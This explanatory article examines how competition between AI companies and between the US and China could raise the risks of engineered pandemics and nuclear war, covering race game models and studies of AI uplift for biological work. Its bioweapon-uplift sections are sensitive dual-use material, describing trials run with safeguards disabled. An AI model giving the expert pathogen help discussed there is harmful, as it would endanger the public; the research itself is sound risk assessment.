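# How AI race dynamics could raise the risks of engineered pandemics and nuclear conflict

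## What is the AI race, and what does it have to do with pandemics and nuclear war?

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states speed up the development of artificial intelligence mainly to get ahead of rivals. The leading companies are mostly American, and the competing states are the United States and China. Some researchers in AI safety and international relations fear that this competition could worsen the existing dangers of a pandemic that starts with a deliberately altered pathogen and of nuclear war.

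The leading companies hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, which means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. The next step would be superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Nobody knows when either will arrive. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Expected dates have become much earlier since then, and a few writers think AGI is already here.

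The reason to want to be first, rather than merely early, is that the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. AGI could do most of the work that now needs people, including research, so a state with many copies of it could speed up its economy and its weapons development together. The state could also use the copies to improve AI itself, so that a lead of a few months would widen instead of closing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) treat this prize as what makes the contest a race. They point out that a race needs a finishing line, which is why there is no GDP race. Whether any lead would bring dominance is contested, but a government could act on the fear of a rival's dominance without being sure it would happen.

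An engineered pandemic is one caused by a pathogen that people have intentionally altered or designed, whether it is released deliberately or accidentally. Deterrence helps prevent nuclear war because, as BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, explains, a state that launches a nuclear strike risks receiving one in return. A state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack is called its second-strike capability. Missile submarines are often the most resilient part of this capability because they are so hard to find. When both sides have it, the result is mutually assured destruction, in which each side's retaliation would destroy the other, so neither gains by attacking.

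In 2023 a large group of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, did not address whether rushing to build AI makes pandemics or nuclear war more likely.

### The race in late 2026

American companies lead the AI race, but they have to keep releasing better models to stay ahead. In July 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press story *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026). Three other Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba,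 released or previewed strong models between April and August.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI depend on who measures it and how. A report from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behist*. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put the performance difference between the two countries' top models at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, described China as "trailing substantially" in a clip played on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*. These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Models a few percentage points apart on a test can still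 differ meaningfully in what they can do, and a four-month lag may look substantial to a government that expects rapid change. Kimi K3's fall from third to ninth in about two months is consistent with a cycle in which Chinese developers nearly catch up, American ones release something new, and the gap widens again.

For pandemic risk, the lag in open-weight models matters more than the ranking. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a dangerous request or close an account, but it cannot recall a model's parameters once thousands of people have downloaded them. If the lag is about four months, safeguards that exist only on American companies' servers may protect the world for about that long.

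In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan describes the country in its opening as being in a race for global dominance in AI. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who run competing companies, publicly agreed with him. President Trump declined the next day because of competition with China. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation but named none, and said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins".

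China's top leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance, but in the same speeches and documents they have also called for controlling the risks and for a global governance framework. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a warning about AI that named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as tools that make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to ABC News, he was largely worried about what hostile forces might do to China with such tools. A security ministry with that worry has a reason to want strong AI of its own, whether or not anyone in Beijing is thinking about superintelligence.

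### Are the two states racing to AGI?

Despite all the talk of a race, several specialists think that China's government is not running one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, has argued this most forcefully. In a 2026 chapter called *The most dangerous fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concluded that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2025, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that US companies are racing each other to AGI and using the spectre of Chinese AGI as their justification.

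Part of the evidence comes from official Chinese documents, which Yi-Ling Liu reviewed for Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive plan for the national strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI applications through industry, with economic growth and an ageing population as the pressing concerns. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention general AI, but it promises only to "explore development paths" towards it, which does not suggest a crash programme.

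Spending follows a similar pattern. Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which Liu considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. In the US, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. By contrast, Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do talk about AGI, had raised around $2 billion in total, according to Liu.

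This case has gaps. Low spending does not prove low ambition, because since October 2022 US export controls have limited the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and a country short of chips would look much the same whether or not its leaders wanted AGI. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want it. A secret programme would leave few traces in published plans, so Rendall and colleagues write only that China "does not yet appear bent" on racing to superintelligence. The sources are also not fully independent. Liu based much of her article on a paper she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite both that paper and his chapter, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate findings would be. Still, Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reads the AI+ plan in much the same way, as the work of a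 party that asks what a technology can do for its economic and political goals in the next five years.

The American government is also inconsistent about racing. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI czar, defined victory as the world running on American technology rather than Chinese, which is a competition for market share. The administration has also allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed China was months away from world domination.

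Part of the explanation is that the story of a race has been useful to the people who tell it. Transformer cites a report that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose a bill on safety testing, arguing that it would let China take the lead. Liu allows that other advocates are sincere, and people who stand to benefit from a claim can still be right. But their interest is a reason to look for evidence about China that does not come from companies asking for money or lighter rules.

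On the fairest reading, the leading American companies are racing to AGI, and the US government has adopted the language of a race and some of the conduct. China is competing hard, mostly to spread AI through its economy and become independent of foreign suppliers, but this could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the American story of a race with China takes hold, China may feel compelled to join, and a story that was mistaken at first would become true.

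The dispute does not settle whether the race is dangerous, because the risks come from different kinds of competition. Competition between companies is enough to create pressure to weaken the safeguards in their products, even if the Chinese government has no interest in AGI. A war over AI would require governments to fear one another, which they could do even if their beliefs about a rival's programme were false.

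### The effect of AI and the effect of racing

Writers on this subject often conflate the claim that AI raises the risk of a pandemic or a nuclear war with the claim that racing to build AI raises it further. The first claim can be true without the second, and much of the published evidence concerns only the first.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which grew out of workshops with more than 300 participants, breaks risk into three factors that multiply: the threat (who might do harm, and with what abilities), the vulnerability of the systems in their way, and the consequences if they succeed. AI may increase all three by extending what malicious people can do, adding opaque parts to already complicated systems, and shortening the time available to respond. Even a careful developer with no competitors to race against would have to deal with most of these problems.

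Racing is also thought to add to the danger in other ways. A race leaves less time between the arrival of a capability and the need to deal with it. It also draws money and staff away from safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account of racing includes sacrificing some safety for competitive advantage, and formal models of the race make the same assumption. Racing also damages relations between rivals, who keep secrets, expect the worst of each other and find it harder to cooperate, even on research that would make both of them safer.

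We can separate the two effects by asking whether the danger would be smaller if the same system arrived later, with safeguards ready and relations calmer. Any part of the danger that would disappear can fairly be attributed to racing, and the rest to AI itself.

Suppose a chatbot could give a person with little training expert help in making a biological weapon. Racing could lead its developer to release it before thoroughly testing its safeguards, and before makers of synthetic DNA worldwide have begun screening orders and customers. If it were released after both steps, fewer people could turn its help into harm, and that difference is the risk due to racing. Some risk would remain whenever it was released, since a determined user may get past any one barrier.

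Experts dispute whether an AI system could make missile submarines much easier to find. Such a system would weaken second-strike capability whenever it arrived, so that effect would come from AI itself. If it arrived later, navies would have more time to develop countermeasures, and if relations were calmer, a government would be less likely to see the discovery as a prelude to an attack.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes opposing views on whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the dangerous period is the run-up to AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals have and may miscalculate. A long run-up prolongs that uncertainty, so a faster and more transparent race might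 be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, which matters more as the systems grow stronger. If racing makes developers and governments more secretive, as Rendall and colleagues expect, the fast and transparent race Kreps has in mind may not be possible.

Supporters of racing also reply that the question assumes the same developer would build the same system, only later. A country that slows down does not delay everyone else, and it may let a less careful rival finish first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would improve safety, because the leader could use part of it to take extra precautions at the critical moment. Faster development would also bring benefits such as cures for diseases sooner, and stronger models give safety researchers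 more realistic systems to study. These are serious points, but they assume that the leader would stop to use its lead for precautions, and Trump's answer to Amodei in September is a reason to doubt that.

The pathways by which racing might add to the two risks are these:

- AI companies weaken or rush the safeguards that keep their models from helping people make biological weapons.
- States start or revive biological weapons programmes because they suspect a rival of doing the same with AI's help.
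- One state launches a preventive attack on another's AI programme, that is, an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.
- Nuclear-armed states come to doubt that they could retaliate after a first strike, and grow readier to use their weapons early.
- Leaders in a crisis act on mistaken AI analysis or advice that their armed forces adopted in haste.

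## Does competition make developers and states accept more danger?

Most of these pathways assume that people who fear losing a race will accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of when that happens. The model can show which features of a race would push rivals towards danger if each pursued its own interests, but not how companies and governments really behave. It suggests that the danger depends a lot on how much the rivals mind losing to each other.

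### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

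A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the model, a team without rivals would choose complete safety because it would win no matter how many precautions it took. All the danger therefore comes from racing and none from AI itself, which makes the model easy to interpret but unrealistic.

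Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8. That would give the follower a payoff of almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win, so it would overtake. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level until the follower would no longer gain by overtaking.

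We can find that point for any lead, D. If the leader's safety is s, the follower has to go below s − D to win, and its payoff is then almost s − D. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). The follower holds back when

s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity between teams (D/e), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If enmity is 1, with the same teams and technology, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

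The leader does not become more careful once the follower has given up, because any extra caution would make it lose the race. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the follower's safety level in this situation as (1 − e)D/e, which is 0.2 in the example with enmity of 0.5. At that level, the follower's score exactly equals the leader's.

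A binding agreement to be completely safe would benefit both teams, even if it did not change who won. It would raise the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. Without an agreement, each team has a reason to cut its safety a little whenever the other does. Similarly, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reserved the right in their policies to relax their safeguards if others did, as Brundage noted in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues.

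The figures of 60% and 80% depend on the assumption that giving up one unit of safety yields exactly one unit of speed. Nobody has measured that trade-off for AI, so the figures are not forecasts, and the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

### What rivals know and how far apart they are

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk when teams' capabilities vary at random. If each capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the formulas produce these results:

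| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous in every row, and so do more teams, except that in the middle row, if capabilities vary much more widely than this, extra teams make it less likely that a weak, reckless one will win. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams have no idea where they stand, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would win them the race and so are less willing to try.

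This result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, which Emery-Xu and colleagues added to the model. In their version, a state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety, and better performance only improves its chance of winning. State 1 beats state 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6 a performance edge of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time, and as m grows without limit the original model returns. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because there is little point in sacrificing safety for speed if luck will settle the outcome.

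Luck also affects whether information about rivals makes a race safer. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut safety sharply when they learn they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main plotted example, with enmity of 0.9, rivals who know each other's capabilities are safer than rivals who know only their own until m, which rises as luck matters less, reaches about 6. Above that, they are in more danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues think low values of m describe the early stages of a technology, when nobody knows what will work, and high values describe the final stages.

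The researchers illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that Soviet factories were producing them "like sausages". The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four, so better information might have prevented the rush. Information had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. President Eisenhower had not been treating the American satellite programme as urgent, and the public news that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead started the space race. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they do not test the model because the researchers picked them to fit it.

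*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, found that a larger lead does not always make a race safer, although it does in the original model. In the draft's model, two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period they can either use it or wait until they understand it better. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, but one that still has a real chance may use a technology it barely understands, because waiting means losing. If enmity is high and the weaker state's technology works reasonably well, the race becomes safer when that state catches up. Chinese developers seem to be months rather than years behind, so they look more like the state that still has a chance than the one that gives up.

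Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example with low enmity, if using the newest version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, neither state uses it while one is ahead. If research cuts that chance below about 17%, both use the newest version at every stage, and the overall risk rises. Further safety improvements then lower the overall risk. The effect is weaker between bitter rivals, who would use the technology anyway.

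The three models differ on how leads and information affect the danger, but in all of them lower enmity either reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged. This is their most robust result, and it suggests that governments may increase the danger when they try to win a race by treating the other side as a mortal threat.

### Is racing a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither defects than if both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine this comparison using payoff tables for two countries. The table below shows what one country gets in each outcome, first as supporters of racing see it and then after two corrections.

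| Outcome for one country | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After also doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the supporters' numbers, racing is a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 4 instead of 3 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 2 instead of 0 by racing against a rival that also races. But if both race, each gets 2, when each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

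Counting the dangers of a race lowers the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race. This makes the outcome worse but does not change either side's best move. Accounting for the possibility that the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that only this second change stops racing from being the dominant strategy.

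This is strictly true but less reassuring than it seems. With these numbers, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would race. Restraint becomes attractive only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. If it were worth 2.5, for example, a country would do better to hold back as long as it put the chance of its rival racing below one in three. The exact threshold means little, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intended only the order of the payoffs to matter. But with payoffs in that order, trust and reliable information could be enough to keep both sides out of a race, which they could not do in a true prisoner's dilemma.

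The dilemma also disappears if a race between the two countries would be worse than losing to a rival that raced alone. Human extinction would be worse than foreign domination, at least for most people. If a race made extinction likely enough, a country should stay out even if it knew its rival would compete. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it out of their numbers. Root (2026) makes the related point in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, to game models of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

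Racing is a prisoner's dilemma only if each side would rather race alone than have both hold back, would rather both hold back than both race, and would rather both race than be left behind. Whether these conditions hold depends on unsettled facts about AI. Governments will act on what they believe about those facts, so a government convinced that the winner gains total dominance will behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma even if it is not.

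### What the models leave out

These models include only the competitors' losses. A pandemic or a nuclear war would also kill people in countries outside the race, and a self-interested developer will give those deaths too little weight, even if it has no rivals.

Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $100 million and reduce the chance of a pandemic by one in 10,000. If the pandemic would cost the world $10 trillion, the safeguard is worth $1 billion to the world on average. But a company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, so the safeguard is worth at most $50 million to its owners. If they cared only about profit, they would not buy it. These numbers are invented, but a real company could also cause more harm than it could pay for. Ending the race would not solve this problem, though regulation or legal liability might. We therefore cannot blame competition for every safeguard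 a company fails to adopt.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues assumes that only the winner's safety matters. This fits a disaster caused by the most advanced system, but it fits biological misuse poorly, because someone who wants to cause a pandemic can use the fifth-best model if it is capable enough and has weaker safeguards. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closer with a version in which the loser's safety also counts. Both states then take more risks, partly because each gets only some of the benefit of its own caution. The original model may therefore understate how much racing raises the risk of a pandemic.

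It may also overstate the problem because safety measures do not always slow development much. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions costs money and may annoy legitimate researchers, but it need not delay the next model by much, so a company could keep the filter and still race hard.

The models are also incomplete accounts of war. In them, disaster comes from the technology itself, so the losing side cannot attack the leader before the leader finishes. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the historical evidence on whether arms races lead to war as mixed. They cite a 1997 study which found that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but that nuclear build-ups and races between bitter rivals were not.

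### The case for racing

The case for racing is strongest if a country cannot stop its rivals from racing. Even Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if it were certain that its rival would race regardless.

Supporters can also cite the model's equation, in which a leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity (D/e), so a large enough lead allows complete safety. At enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 removes the risk. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument for a healthy American lead, which he also expected to give Washington enough bargaining power to set up an international safety regime.

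Trying to build a lead may also increase enmity. If a country doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but raises enmity from 0.4 to 0.8 in doing so, its safety stays at 0.5. A lead is also hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where only the highest level would stop a determined state from stealing a model. Competitors can also train their own systems on a leading model's answers. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms Washington offered.

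Another argument is that racing brings defences sooner. Advanced AI might help researchers develop vaccines, find weaknesses in software before attackers do, and work out how to control even more powerful AI. If a reckless group will have dangerous tools by a certain date, the world is better off if careful people get similar tools a year earlier.

Racing for a lead helps only if rivals and terrorists don't also get the same capabilities sooner. They probably would, because theft, imitation and open-weight releases spread a leader's progress to everyone else. Racing also leaves less time for research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. AI systems that do research could make up some of the lost time by working faster than people, but legislatures and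 treaty negotiators would still need months or years. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also much less useful if competition keeps a developer from stopping when it finds one.

The argument from authoritarianism may be the most persuasive to governments. A dictatorship with superintelligence might be able to watch and manipulate its people so thoroughly that nobody could overthrow it. Rendall and colleagues call this a reasonable fear but add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. An authoritarian government might also be less careful. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a race with such a government is more dangerous if it minds a disaster less than its rival does.

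In the same model, though, a democracy that races against such a government lowers its own safety in response. The argument also requires a judgement about how much danger to accept for a democratic victory. Suppose an authoritarian rival would win with a 10% risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the rival's victory is worth 0.45 to the democracy, which should then accept up to a 55% risk of disaster to win the race itself. Anyone who finds that absurd must think enmity should be much lower. At an enmity of 0.1, the highest acceptable risk is 19%.

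Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind racing also make it extremely dangerous. If every state knows that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a state about to lose the race has a strong reason to do something desperate. If the advantage would be small or brief, states have less to fear from losing, but also less reason to race.

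Kreps argues for a faster race because it would shorten the uncertain period before AGI. Her argument starts from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. The dilemma is worse when states cannot tell what their rivals have. Between 1945 and 1962, she notes, the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply unsure of each other. AI is even harder to observe than missiles, but AGI, once it exists, might help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

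Her argument, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, depends on rivals being able to see roughly how far along each other is, for example from published test results or the computing power and electricity a project uses. She admits that a state that discloses its progress while its rival hides may put itself at a disadvantage. In formal modelling by Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness helps when rivals are far apart or progress is hard to predict, but does harm when they are close together near the finish. Openness could therefore make a war by miscalculation less likely but a careless release more likely. A government that learned its rival was only two months behind would have less reason to fear a surprise, but more reason to skip safety tests.

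## How much could AI help someone cause an engineered pandemic?

The danger of a company weakening its biological safeguards depends on how much help its model could give without them. Researchers call this help uplift: how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other resources available to them. Anyone who can use a chatbot can also search the internet, so a chatbot that only repeats what a search would have found provides close to zero uplift, however alarming its answers look.

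AI might lower the barriers that have so far kept most people from making biological weapons. Few people know much biology, and fewer can work out why an experiment has failed. An AI system might provide this knowledge to someone with no expert to ask. That would be an effect of AI itself rather than of racing, but the amount of help models give limits how much racing can add to the risk. If they gave none, releasing them carelessly would not make a pandemic more likely.

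### Which systems could help, and whom

General chatbots can explain methods, plan work and suggest why an attempt failed. Agents, which run on the same models, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Both would mainly increase the number of people who can do what experts already can.

Biological AI models learn from data such as gene or protein sequences to predict or design biological molecules. They could help skilled scientists make things that do not exist in nature, so they may make the worst possible pandemic more severe without greatly increasing the number of people who could start one. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that a Stanford team used generative AI to design a synthetic virus that infects bacteria rather than people. It also reports a warning from researchers at six universities that developers often release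 biological models without basic safety assessments.

Developers cannot simply leave dangerous knowledge out of AI models, because medicine needs much of it. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind researcher's point that the information used to make a vaccine can also help create a weapon.

AI agents are making the two kinds of system harder to separate. People once needed some skill in both programming and biology to use a biological AI model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI for biological risks, now asks agents to rebuild such models from published papers. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the models Astra rebuilt reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for those rebuilt by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a range of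 78% to 107% for the next model, depending on the task. In both cases, SecureBio tested a version of Astra without biological safeguards. People who could not have built these tools themselves may soon be able to have an agent build them, though they would still need training to know what to do with the output.

The risk also depends heavily on who receives the help. The yearly risk of a successful attack is roughly the number of people who try, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. Suppose that each year 20 untrained people try, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, and one trained scientist tries, with a 1 in 200 chance. The untrained people contribute 0.2 percentage points of risk and the scientist 0.5. An AI system that tripled the untrained people's chances would add 0.4 points, while one that doubled the scientist's would add 0.5. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real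 ones, but they show why a study of novices cannot determine how large the danger is.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model, informed by historical cases and expert judgement, to estimate risk from test results. Its main scenario requires AI to help more science graduates both make a complex pathogen and plan an attack. Experts disagree about how seriously to take such threats, especially from people acting alone.

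### What AI adds on paper

The first careful studies found that AI gave people little extra help. In a 2024 study for RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked people to plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a similar trial that year with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. With AI, accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. These findings were reasonable for the models of the time, but companies have long since replaced those models.

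AI models' test scores improved first. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about laboratory problems. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on the test's questions in their own specialities. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored about 61% on the test in SecureBio's assessment, compared with an expert baseline of about 22%. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported in 2025 that models had overtaken PhD-level researchers at troubleshooting.

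Untrained people can now use some of this knowledge, at least for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Ten of the participants had no science background and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one longer computing task each. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

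However, the models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so on many questions the novices may have added little and occasionally replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The study shows that novices got good answers from the models despite the safeguards and their own inexperience. It is weaker evidence of what they could do with those answers.

Recent trials with trained scientists have also found that AI helps, whereas those in 2024 found no statistically significant benefit. Anthropic found in 2025 that PhD-level participants scored nearly twice as high on a written task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial with 33 PhD-level biologists, those using AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 on a written plan, compared with 0.37 for those without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders judged none of the plans fully workable.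 So AI now seems to help scientists plan dangerous work, but not yet well enough for the plans to succeed as written.

### The Active Site trial

Before 2026, the public studies of AI's help with hands-on laboratory work were short or had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study, which the non-profit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the biological filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught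 either group how to do the tasks.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In the task where the gap was clearest, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. They combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. They devised this combined analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

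Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend. That is fair, but the trial provides little evidence about small effects. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few participants finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing. We can conclude that mid-2025 models did not give novices a large advantage, but they may have given them a smaller one.

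The participants' experience helps explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of one. On one task the models often gave wrong details, which a beginner would struggle to spot. In the only task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost some confidence in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

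### How much of a barrier is laboratory skill?

Sceptics have long argued that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practising and watching others and find hard to put into words. The Active Site trial is the best evidence for their view. When it began, AI models were already beating most virologists on troubleshooting questions, yet novices with the same models barely did better in a laboratory than novices with a search engine. High test scores show that a model can answer experts' questions, but beginners may not know what to ask.

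Real attackers would also face obstacles that the trial removed. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately rather than as one project. A person who completed every task would still have been far from causing a pandemic.

Hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than sceptics suppose, even without AI. More than half of the internet group succeeded at a task that the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Five people completed all the core tasks with only the internet to guide them. These results are not evidence of uplift from AI, and a stocked laboratory helped a great deal, but they mean sceptics cannot assume that tacit knowledge always takes years of training to acquire.

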